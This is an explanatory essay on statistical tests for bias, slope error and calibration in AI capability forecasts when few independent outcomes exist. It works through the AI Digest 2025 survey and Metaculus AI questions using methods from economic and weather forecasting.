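# Testing AI capability forecasts for systematic bias when few independent cases exist

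## What a biased forecast is, and why AI offers few independent cases

An AI capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement about what AI systems will be able to do. Examples are a prediction of the best score on a programming test at the end of next year and a probability that some model will cross a danger threshold by then. Forecasting platforms, research institutes and small groups of enthusiasts have collected such forecasts for years, and enough of the dates have now passed that people can compare them with the outcomes.

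People who test AI forecasts for bias disagree about what they find. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. He concluded that nearly everyone except the company leaders had expected too little. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a different measure and reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that influential forecasts put the length of task that AI can complete far above what OpenAI and Google record in their own research work. Both claim a bias, but whether either is right depends on how bias is defined and how many independent outcomes support the claim.

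### Error, bias and luck

A forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast. If forecasters expect the best AI system to score 60% on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and it scores 70%, the error is +10 points. A positive error means progress was faster than forecast.

Bias is the average error that would remain if the same forecasters, working in the same way, could repeat the exercise over many independent periods. Nobody can observe it directly. We can observe only the average error in a single sample, which combines the bias with the effects of chance events that year.

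An unbiased forecaster can miss in the same direction on every benchmark, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that AI has slow years, in which benchmark scores rise by 20 points, and fast years, in which they rise by 40, and that the two are equally likely. A sensible forecaster who cannot tell which is coming predicts a rise of 30 on each of ten benchmarks. The year turns out fast, and all ten scores rise 10 points more than predicted. The forecaster's bias is still zero, because in a slow year all ten would have risen 10 points less than predicted. But someone who saw only the fast year could take the ten identical errors as overwhelming evidence that the forecaster is too timid. Raising the next forecast by 10 points to correct for them would introduce a bias.

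This is not far from what Todd reports of himself. In early 2025, he writes, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade, so he often forecast halfway between the two, and then the faster trend held. (He adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which is closer to a real fault of method.)

Runkle and Keane explain in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?* that one can test forecasters by checking whether their errors are predictable. An error is systematic, rather than bad luck, if someone could have predicted its direction using only what the forecasters could have known at the time.

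Many forecasts are given as probabilities or ranges, and average error does not capture all the ways these can be wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the outcome, which should be 80% for 80% intervals. Coverage is different from bias, since a forecaster with no bias can have poor coverage if the intervals are centred correctly but too narrow, and one with a large bias can have excellent coverage if the intervals are wide enough.

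### The AI Digest survey about 2025

These definitions can be applied to a survey of AI forecasts run by AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI. AI Digest worked with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 respondents remained after filtering. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, through their mailing list and through their own networks. A few well-known researchers published their answers, which may have led some of their followers to take part.

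According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. Any bias in their answers reflects this group, and a sample of economists or members of the public might well be biased in a different direction.

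There were eleven questions, all optional, about the end of 2025: five on benchmarks, four on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one on revenue and one on public concern. For the numerical questions, the group's forecast is the median of the individual respondents' median predictions. These are the results, with errors on percentage scales in percentage points:

| Question | What it measures | Start value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
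|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering; 0 is the starting code, 1 an expert's reference solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Share of 500 real software issues in Python projects resolved | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Share of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests solved | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | Share of simple tasks on a desktop computer completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
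| FrontierMath | Share of extremely hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| Lab revenue | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| Public concern | Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 |

Some of the starting values given to respondents are questionable, which matters because people base their forecasts on them. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1. The questionnaire may therefore have caused part of the 20-point error. The starting value for revenue relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion, and that respondents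 who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion from that figure. This is still well below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated number explains only part of the error.

Even the recorded outcomes can change. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction alone doubled the forecast error on that question.

### What a significance test can find in four errors

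The forecast errors on the four benchmarks that share a percentage scale are −7.1, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points, which average +6.6. On its face, that average suggests that forecasters expect slightly too little.

To run a significance test on these numbers, an analyst assumes that the bias is zero and calculates the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, which is called the P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the hypothesis being tested.

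The usual test statistic is the average error divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from sample to sample. The four errors have a standard deviation of 12.1 points. Dividing that by the square root of four gives a standard error of 6.0, and the test statistic is about 1.1. If there were no bias, four cases would produce a value at least that far from zero 36% of the time. This P value of 0.36 is well above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

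The four errors are compatible with a bias of zero, but also with forecasters who habitually expect far too much or far too little. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of bias values that the same test would not reject, runs from about −13 to +26 points. Concluding that the forecasters had no bias would therefore be a mistake, and Greenland and colleagues list it among the common misreadings of a test, because data that fit a bias of zero usually fit many other values too.

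The power of a test is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size if that bias exists. Suppose the true bias equaled the sample estimate of 6.6 points, with the same scatter from benchmark to benchmark. Four benchmarks would then produce a significant result about one time in eight. An 80% chance of detection would require either a true bias of around 26 points or a survey of close to thirty benchmarks.

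Even these figures make the survey look better than it should. They depend on a one-point gain at 5% being worth the same as a one-point gain at 85%, which is doubtful. They also depend on the four errors being independent, meaning that knowing one would not help predict the others.

An analyst who treats linked errors as independent can also get a tiny P value from forecasters with no bias. As Greenland and colleagues stress, a small P value signals that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not identify which one failed.

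### Why 421 respondents are not 421 cases

Counting forecasters instead of benchmarks makes the evidence of bias look stronger than it is. On one benchmark, Cybench, 345 respondents gave a forecast. Suppose their individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. If each respondent counted as an independent case, the standard error of their average would be about 1.1 points, and an error of +20 points would be about 18 standard errors from zero.

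The calculation shows only that the crowd's median forecast was close to 62%, give or take a couple of points. The 345 answers provide almost no evidence about whether the same crowd would fall 20 points short again, because all of them forecast the same outcome, 82%. Another ten thousand respondents would narrow the uncertainty in the median to a fraction of a point, but there would still be only one outcome. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of cases, where a case is one question with one outcome, however many people forecast it.

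Coverage has the same problem. On the revenue question, 111 respondents gave valid 80% intervals, and Epoch AI found that 57.7% of these contained the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, 87.0% of 146 intervals did. Each percentage counts many people's forecasts of a single event, so the two figures are only weak evidence that respondents were overconfident about revenue and slightly underconfident about SWE-bench Verified. If revenue had grown threefold instead of nearly fivefold, many more of the same intervals would probably have contained the outcome.

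Economists ran into this problem decades ago with inflation forecasts. Most studies before *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (Keane and Runkle, 1990) had rejected the hypothesis that professional forecasters' predictions were rational. Keane and Runkle did not reject it, and one of the four reasons they give is that their method allowed for errors correlated across forecasters. When an oil shock surprises every forecaster at once, a method that treats their errors as independent will find irrationality too easily.

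Counting questions instead of people is correct, but it leaves few AI cases because most questions have not come due. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 whose outcomes are known, and many of those concern hydrogen prices, carbon capture or nuclear weapons. The next batch resolves in 2030. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned a set of AI questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019. A larger share of these, 69 of 111, had resolved by June 2023, but most of them came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after it.

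The questions that do resolve tend to resolve together. A new training method that makes models better at long chains of reasoning will lift scores in mathematics, programming and hacking in the same year. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because all five draw on one underlying capability. In the extreme case, five benchmarks that move in lockstep carry the information of one. (There is a standard formula for the cases in between.)

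The AI Digest survey contains an example of such a common shock. In late December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. This already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards overshot, with a median somewhat above the eventual 40.7%. The survey's leaderboard includes 138 people from the earlier group and 275 from the later one. The announcement would have changed an analyst's diagnosis from pessimism about mathematics, based on the early answers alone, to mild optimism, based on the late answers alone.

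Forecasts made at about the same time about the same period form a round, and the same surprises can affect all of them. If the concern is that a fast or slow year could move most of the answers together, the number of rounds matters more than the number of questions, and rounds are even scarcer. AI Digest's survey has one round with known outcomes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the second, which closed in January 2026 and covers a year that has not yet ended.

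Two rounds would also be weak evidence of bias. The unbiased forecaster who faces fast and slow years at even odds will err in the same direction twice in a row half the time, and five times in a row one time in sixteen. Since one in sixteen is still above the conventional 5 percent threshold, it would take six annual rounds, all wrong in the same direction, for that pattern alone to be statistically significant.

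Anyone who infers a bias from the record of AI forecasts therefore needs to establish whether the errors so far suggest a tendency to err in one direction that will recur, and whether a record this short could have revealed such a tendency if it existed.

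## Splitting forecast error into bias, slope and scatter

The AI Digest survey's average error of +6.6 points on four benchmarks measures only one kind of forecast error. Forecasters can be right on average and still overestimate results on the benchmarks they are most optimistic about and underestimate results on the others. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, showed how to separate these errors. They studied business economists' predictions of the American economy, and economists still use their regression to test forecasts for bias.

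### How the split works

Write P for a forecast, A for the outcome and u for the error, A − P. The usual summary of the errors is the mean squared error, the average of u². The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

mean squared error = (mean outcome − mean forecast)² + variance of the errors

The first term is the bias component. Adding the average error to every forecast would remove it.

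To split the variance of the errors, plot the outcomes against the forecasts and fit a straight line by least squares:

A = a + bP + v

Here a is the intercept, b is the slope and v is the residual, the distance of each outcome from the line. Subtracting P from both sides gives u = a + (b − 1)P + v. Least squares makes v uncorrelated with P, so the variance of the errors is (1 − b)² times the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the residuals. The full split is therefore:

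mean squared error = (mean outcome − mean forecast)² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + variance of residuals

The three terms measure bias, slope and scatter. If the slope b is 0.5, a benchmark forecast to score 20 points above the average forecast will, on average, score only 10 points above the average outcome. The forecasts are too spread out, and pulling them towards their mean would improve them. If b is above 1, they are too bunched together. Scatter is the error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the forecasts.

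Forecasts with no bias or slope error have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test checks both at once by comparing the squared error of the original forecasts with the squared error left after fitting the line. If fitting the line reduces the error by much more than chance would explain, the test rejects the forecasts as biased, badly sloped or both.

### The split applied to four benchmarks

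The median forecast was 88 for SWE-bench Verified (outcome 80.9), 62 for Cybench (82), 60 for OSWorld (72.6) and 40 for FrontierMath (40.7). A line fitted to predict outcomes from forecasts has an intercept of 19 and a slope of 0.80. The mean squared error is 152, of which 28% comes from bias, 8% from the slope differing from 1, and 64% from scatter around the line.

Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that a sample will show some bias and some slope error even when the forecasts have neither. If n errors are independent, normally distributed and free of both faults, the expected shares are 1/n for bias, 1/n for slope and the rest for scatter. With four cases that means 25%, 25% and 50%. The survey's bias share of 28% is close to the 25% expected by chance, and its slope share is smaller.

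The joint test gives a P value of 0.64, the same as the scatter share. They match because, under the same assumptions, the P value equals the scatter share raised to the power (n − 2)/2, and that power is 1 when n = 4. With four cases, bias and slope together would have to make up more than 95% of the squared error to be significant at the 5% level. With ten cases the threshold falls to 53%, and with twenty to 28%.

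More flexible methods do worse with so few cases. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, split the error into miscalibration (the part that relabelling the forecasts would remove), discrimination (how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones) and uncertainty (how much the outcomes vary). They fit any curve that never falls as the forecast rises, which can reveal faults that a straight line would miss. But such a curve passes almost exactly through the survey's four points, so it would attribute 99.9% of the squared error to miscalibration and almost none to scatter. Gneiting and Resin also use resampling to put uncertainty bands around their estimates, and with four cases those bands matter more than the split itself.

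### Scores and gains give different slopes

An analyst could equally well compare gains instead of final scores. Subtracting the questionnaire's start values (55, 35, 24.5 and 2) from the forecasts gives predicted gains of 33, 27, 35.5 and 38 points. The actual gains were 25.9, 47, 48.1 and 38.7. Each error stays the same, because the same start value is subtracted from both the forecast and the result. But the slope falls from 0.80 to −0.42, which would suggest that larger predicted gains went with smaller actual ones.

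The start values are also open to dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists higher start values for two benchmarks after the o3 announcement (71.7% for SWE-bench Verified and 24% for FrontierMath). With these, the slope is about 2. Some respondents answered before the announcement and others after, so neither set of start values fits everyone.

| Measure | Slope | Standard error of slope | Bias share | Slope share | Scatter share |
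|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.80 | 0.41 | 28% | 8% | 64% |
| Gains over the questionnaire's start values | −0.42 | 1.51 | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Gains over the start values after o3 | 1.99 | 0.58 | 28% | 43% | 29% |

None of the three slopes differs significantly from 1, although taken at face value they would suggest, in turn, forecasts that are slightly too spread out, worse than useless, and far too bunched. With two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval runs from about −1 to 2.6 for scores and from about −7 to 6 for gains over the original start values.

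The slope changes because it depends on how the errors vary with the variable on the horizontal axis. Since A = P + u, the slope equals 1 plus the ratio of the errors' covariance with the forecasts to the variance of the forecasts. The forecast scores range from 40 to 88, while the predicted gains all lie between 27 and 38, and their variance is about one-seventeenth as large. A chance covariance that barely changes the slope for scores can therefore change the slope for gains a great deal. Cybench, which had the smallest predicted gain and nearly the largest actual one, lowers the slope for gains the most. Without it, that slope would be +2.6. The slope for scores is less fragile but still depends heavily on FrontierMath, and dropping that benchmark reduces it from 0.80 to 0.15.

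Mincer and Zarnowitz found a smaller gap of the same kind. In three sets of forecasts of American gross national product for 1953 to 1963, the slopes were between 0.93 and 0.96 for levels and between 0.68 and 0.77 for yearly changes. Mincer and Zarnowitz give two main reasons for the gap. The forecasters' errors were correlated with the previous year's level, so the forecasters had not made full use of it. They also did not know that level exactly, because the official figures were still preliminary. The AI Digest survey has this second problem too. Replacing its outdated Cybench start value of 35% with 45% changes the slope for gains from −0.42 to +0.15.

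The slope for scores is more stable, but it is an easier test of forecasting skill. Benchmarks that start high tend to end high, and the respondents could see the start values. Someone who added the same number of points to every start value would have got a slope of 0.78, almost the same as the survey's 0.80. Gains are a harder test because forecasters have to tell in advance which benchmarks will improve most, and four cases are too few to show whether they could.

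### Grouping by outcome makes good forecasts look biased

Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts because forecasts are available before the outcomes. Regressing forecasts on outcomes instead estimates the average forecast for a given outcome, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get a slope below 1.

Across the survey's four pairs of forecasts and outcomes, regressing the forecasts on the outcomes gives a slope of 0.82. An analyst who expected a slope of 1 might conclude that the forecasts respond too weakly to real differences between benchmarks, and that respondents should spread their forecasts further apart. The correct regression, of outcomes on forecasts, has a slope of 0.80, which is weak evidence that the forecasts are already too spread out.

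Good forecasts should vary less than outcomes, since nobody can predict everything. When errors are unrelated to forecasts, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. The wider range of actual gains than predicted gains in the survey is therefore not alone evidence of a fault in the forecasts.

This also limits a related split devised by the econometrician Henri Theil, whose treatment of forecast accuracy is in *Applied economic forecasting* (Theil, 1966). One version keeps the bias term but replaces the slope and scatter terms with the squared difference between the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, and a term for imperfect correlation. In the survey the standard deviations are 17.1 and 16.8, so the difference contributes almost nothing. But the correlation is only 0.81, so the forecasts ought to be less spread out than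 the outcomes, and the near-zero term is not a sign of good forecasting. Theil also used the regression split, which does not have this problem.

The same mistake can happen without any regression if an analyst sorts cases by how they turned out. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts each item's daily sales, and assumes the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Among items that sold nothing, every forecast was too high, because expected sales cannot be below zero. Among the best sellers, most forecasts were too low, because items end up in that group partly by luck. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast instead and comparing the forecast with average sales in each group, which in his example correctly shows no bias.

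The forecaster from the earlier example predicts a gain of 30 points every year, while the true gain is 20 or 40 with equal probability. If we group the years by outcome, the forecasts are 10 points too low in fast years and 10 points too high in slow ones. Grouping by forecast puts all the years in one group, where the average gain is 30 points and matches the forecast. An analyst who asks how well people predicted the largest advances of recent years is grouping by outcome, and will find that they expected too little even if they had no bias.

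### Noise in the forecasts lowers the slope

Real forecasts contain some noise, such as a careless answer or a small panel that happens to include two enthusiasts. This noise has a predictable effect on the slope. If the underlying forecasts would have a slope of 1, then adding random noise unrelated to the outcomes changes it to:

slope = variance of underlying forecasts / (variance of underlying forecasts + variance of noise)

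Spaeth and Roberts (2026) derive this result for weather forecasts in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*. Meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting points and average the runs, so the average is noisy when there are few runs. Spaeth and Roberts simulated 200,000 cases in which the runs and the real weather came from the same distribution, which made the system perfectly reliable by construction. The slope was still clearly lower with 11 runs per forecast than with 250, where it was close to 1. The slopes for forecast probabilities fell in the same way.

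This happens only when the forecasts are noisy. Unpredictable movements in the outcomes add scatter and make the slope harder to estimate, but they do not systematically lower it.

Because the survey's medians come from hundreds of answers, the choice of respondents adds only around one point of noise, which lowers the slope by less than 1% for scores and by about 7% for gains. Small panels are much noisier. Metaculus' *AI survey* put the same questions to visitors of its forecasting platform, and at one stage its forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld each came from three or four people. Those forecasts moved by 10 to 13 points within a week. Suppose four people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that their average has a standard error of 10 points. If their underlying views varied across the four benchmarks as much as the survey's medians did, the expected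 slope would be 0.74 for scores and 0.14 for gains.

Averaging forecasts, even from a large crowd, does not remove noise that all respondents share, such as an error caused by an outdated start value in the questionnaire.

Economists can partly correct for noise in individual forecasts. In *Testing bias in professional forecasts*, Franses replaces each forecaster's number with the part that the group's average forecast can predict, and then runs the regression. He tried this on 15 professional forecasters of the American economy. For inflation, the 95% interval for the slope included 1 for only two of them in the ordinary regression and for eight in the corrected one. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because up to 168 monthly forecasts per person referred to just 14 yearly outcomes.

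Anyone using noisy forecasts with a low slope should still pull them towards their average, since that reduces the expected error. But noise can produce a low slope even when forecasters don't exaggerate the differences between benchmarks, so a test for exaggeration should first allow for the noise.

### Scores near a ceiling

The possible errors are lopsided when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but as much as 88 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the highest achievable score was probably below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed, and found that the models it ran had together solved only 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore left hardly any room for a positive error, where the actual score is higher than the forecast.

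A ceiling on outcomes can push the slope below 1 even for careful forecasters. The survey's forecasts are medians, so the outcome should be equally likely to land above or below them. Near a ceiling, possible outcomes extend much further below the median than above it, so the average outcome is lower than the median. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression treats forecasts as averages and counts this gap as error.

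One common response is to convert percentages to log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is usually harder to achieve. On this scale, the 7.1-point error on SWE-bench Verified becomes −0.55 and the 12.6-point error on OSWorld becomes +0.57, so the two errors are nearly equal in size.

In log-odds, the survey's slope is 0.65 instead of 0.80. The bias share drops from 28% to 17%, and the slope share rises from 8% to 21%. The joint test is still not significant (P = 0.61). Neither scale is obviously right. The log-odds scale assumes a ceiling of 100%, but the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified may be lower. An analyst should choose a scale before seeing the errors, because trying both and reporting the more striking split exploits chance.

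### The version for probabilities

Many AI forecasts are probabilities of events that either happen or do not. A straight line suits them badly, because it can predict frequencies below 0% or above 100%. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a regression that avoids this by working with log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast probability

As before, well-calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An intercept above 0 with a slope of 1 means events happen more often than forecast. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, for example, events given a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, and events given a 10% chance happen 25% of the time.

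People who build AI forecasting systems use the same regression, which they call Platt scaling, to correct their systems' probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such systems, found that Platt scaling improved the systems' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0.

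The regression can fail altogether when there are very few events. The AI Digest survey had four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, and three of them could be resolved. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. Raising the intercept always improves the regression's fit to three successes out of three, so the best estimate of it is infinite.

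### How often these tests would detect a real fault

A test has the right size if, at the 5% level, it rejects fault-free forecasts 5% of the time. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test has the right size even with four cases if the residuals are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, but it may still have little power to detect faulty forecasts.

Assume the scatter has a standard deviation of 12 points and the forecasts are as spread out as the survey's four forecasts. The joint test would then detect a true bias of 6.6 points about 8% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for the simpler test of the average error. The joint test is weaker because it also has to allow for an incorrect slope. It would detect a true slope of 0.5 about 10% of the time, and a true slope of zero, meaning that the outcomes were unrelated to the forecasts, only 22% of the time. A pure bias would have to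 be about 47 points for the joint test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Economic forecasts show the effect of this lack of power. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the joint test to the forecasts of 79 people who had answered at least 12 of 42 quarterly surveys between 1968 and 1979. Nearly everyone had underestimated inflation. The test rejected 76% of the inflation forecasts among people with 20 or more surveys, but only 17% among those with 12 to 19. For the other five economic variables, the rates were 14% and 2%. The two groups had answered over much the same period, so differences in the years covered do not explain the gap. Zarnowitz concluded that the shorter records alone would have made the forecasts look too good.

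He suggests using a looser significance level when the record is short. At the 10% level, the test rejected 47% of the inflation forecasts in the group with shorter records. A looser level also produces more false alarms, which may be acceptable if missing a real bias would have serious consequences.

In *Testing for Bias in Forecasts for Independent Multinomial Outcomes*, Franses and Paap (2025) simulated a test for probability forecasts that is closely related to Cox's regression. They used events with four possible results and ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. With 50 cases, which they call quite small, the test rejected unbiased forecasts close to 5% of the time. Its power rose quickly as the number of cases increased to 100 and 250.

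Unlike their simulated cases, real forecasts are often not independent. Mincer and Zarnowitz counted 64 forecasts of increases in gross national product and found that 43 were too low. They put the probability of getting at least that many by chance at 0.004. But the 64 forecasts came from eight sets of predictions that covered at most eleven different years between them, so a few years of unexpectedly strong growth could have produced most of the underestimates.

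## Testing probabilities and intervals against a handful of outcomes

The simplest way to test forecasts against a few outcomes is to count how many outcomes landed above the median forecast, how many fell outside their intervals, or how many of the predicted events happened. If the forecasts are sound, an analyst can calculate the exact probability of each count, for any sample size and any error distribution. The calculations in this section treat the cases as independent, so they will usually overstate the evidence when outcomes share a cause.

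### Outcomes above and below the median

If a forecaster's medians are right, each outcome is equally likely to land above or below its median. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if that is the case. Five outcomes out of five on the same side are not enough for significance at the 5% level (two-sided P = 0.0625), but six out of six are (P = 0.031). If one outcome falls on the other side, significance requires at least nine cases (eight out of nine gives P = 0.039).

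If an analyst suspected before seeing any outcomes that forecasters underestimate AI capabilities, they could use the one-sided P value, which is 0.031 for five out of five. It counts only surprises in the suspected direction. Choosing the direction after seeing the outcomes doubles the rate of false alarms.

Because the sign test ignores units, it can combine questions that the regression could not. Six of the AI Digest survey's numerical questions measured progress, including the one on revenue, and five of the six outcomes were above the median forecast, which gives a P value of 0.22. But the test also ignores the size of the errors, so FrontierMath's error of 0.7 points counts as much as Cybench's 20. If FrontierMath and RE-Bench had fallen just short of their forecasts instead of just exceeding them, only three of the six outcomes would have been above the median.

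The test also has little power. Suppose forecasts are so low that 80% of outcomes land above their medians. With six independent outcomes, all six would land above their medians only 26% of the time.

### Outcomes outside their intervals

A well-calibrated 80% interval misses the outcome 20% of the time, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. With five intervals, the expected number of misses is one. The probability of three or more is 0.058 and that of four or more is 0.007, so an analyst needs four misses out of five to conclude at the 5% level that the intervals are too narrow. Showing at the same level that 80% intervals are too wide would take at least fourteen intervals, even if every one contained the outcome.

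Forecasts can pass the sign test and fail this one. In 2021 a volunteer reviewed the AI questions on Metaculus, using the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Sixteen numerical questions with a clear bearing on the pace or safety of AI had resolved, eight in the direction of faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight in the other. On direction, the forecasters could not have done better. Yet only two of the sixteen outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where eight should have. The probability of two or fewer is about 0.002, which points to serious overconfidence. (Both of the hits were questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which may be easier to extrapolate.)

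The power of the coverage test depends on how bad the intervals are. With ten 80% intervals, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration at five or more misses. Calibrated intervals produce that many misses 3.3% of the time, but they produce four or more 12% of the time, so a threshold of four would exceed the 5% limit. If the true coverage is 50%, the test rejects 62% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes and for less severe undercoverage.

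| Number of 80% intervals | Misses needed to reject | False-alarm rate | Power if true coverage is 65% | Power if true coverage is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 25% | 62% |
| 15 | 7 | 1.8% | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 40% | 87% |
| 30 | 11 | 2.6% | 49% | 95% |
| 50 | 16 | 3.1% | 72% | over 99% |

Testing fifteen 80% intervals instead of ten does not increase the power to detect that their true coverage is 65%, because the number of misses needed rises from five to seven. Twenty independent questions would probably be enough to detect true coverage of 50%, but detecting 65% takes more than fifty.

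### Where the outcome falls in the forecast distribution

Both tests ignore how far an outcome falls from the median or interval. An outcome just above the median counts the same as one far above it, and an outcome just outside the interval counts the same as one far outside. If forecasters state a full distribution, an analyst can instead use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. An outcome at the forecast's 90th percentile has a PIT of 0.9.

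When forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are uniform, so in the long run a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes how a histogram of the values reveals the common faults. Bias skews the histogram to one side, so forecasters who expect too little progress get too many values near 1. Overconfidence piles values up at both ends, in a U shape. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. The sign test amounts to counting PIT values above 0.5, and the test of 80% intervals amounts to counting values below 0.1 or above 0.9.

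A histogram needs more data than AI forecasts usually supply. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, applied these methods to forecasts of how published experiments would turn out when repeated. In their two smallest sets, of 18 and 21 experiments, some histograms had empty bins.

The average of the PIT values is more useful than the sign test in small samples, and its distribution is known exactly. Five values must average above about 0.75 or below 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose five outcomes land at the 70th, 75th, 80th, 85th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts. The sign test gives a P value of 0.0625, while the average, 0.80, gives 0.017.

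The average gains power but is also sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose forecasters have no directional bias, but their distributions are so narrow that every PIT value is practically 0 or 1. At least four of five outcomes will land on the same side 37.5% of the time, and each time the average will look significant. The sign test would still have the right false-alarm rate. A significant average therefore shows that something is wrong with the forecasts, but only the spread of the values can suggest whether the problem is bias.

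Uniform PIT values do not prove that the forecasts are good. Arnold and colleagues discuss a forecaster who blends the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values are uniform. Many surveys collect only a median and an interval, so the analyst knows which range each PIT value lies in but not the value itself.

### Events with unequal probabilities

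When forecasts are probabilities of events, the binomial distribution no longer applies, because each event has its own probability. The number of events that happen follows a Poisson-binomial distribution instead. An analyst can build it up one event at a time. If the next event has probability p, then:

new probability of k events = (1 − p) × old probability of k events + p × old probability of k − 1 events

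Forecasters gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% for the three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, which imply probabilities of 0.098, 0.371, 0.414 and 0.117 for zero, one, two and three events. All three events happened, so the one-sided P value is 0.117. Cox's regression failed here, but the exact calculation shows that calibrated forecasters would see all three events happen about one time in nine.

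The 2021 review of Metaculus used the same distribution on 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's median probabilities added up to 17.5 events, and 11 happened. If those probabilities were right, the chance of 11 or fewer events would be 0.025, which suggests a bias towards expecting too many developments. But the result depends on which forecast represents the community. With the 25th percentile forecast on each question instead of the median, the expected number falls to 13.7 and the chance rises to 0.25.

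### One disputed resolution

The review's results on "when will X happen" questions were even more fragile. Only seven of the 41 questions had resolved. Six of those had resolved early, but events that happen early are also the first to resolve. The reviewer therefore calculated, for all 41 questions, the probability the community had given to the event happening by the time of the review. That probability was at least 75% for five events, two of which had happened.

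The reviewer knew only the quartiles of each forecast and so could not tell a probability of 75% from one of 95%. If all five probabilities were exactly 75%, the chance of two or fewer events happening would be about 0.10. Higher probabilities would make that outcome less likely, so its chance is at most about 0.10.

According to comments on Metaculus, one of the three events judged not to have happened may deserve to be counted as having happened. With three out of five, the bound rises to 0.37, and the hint of excessive optimism disappears. That hint therefore depends on a single ruling about the wording of one question.

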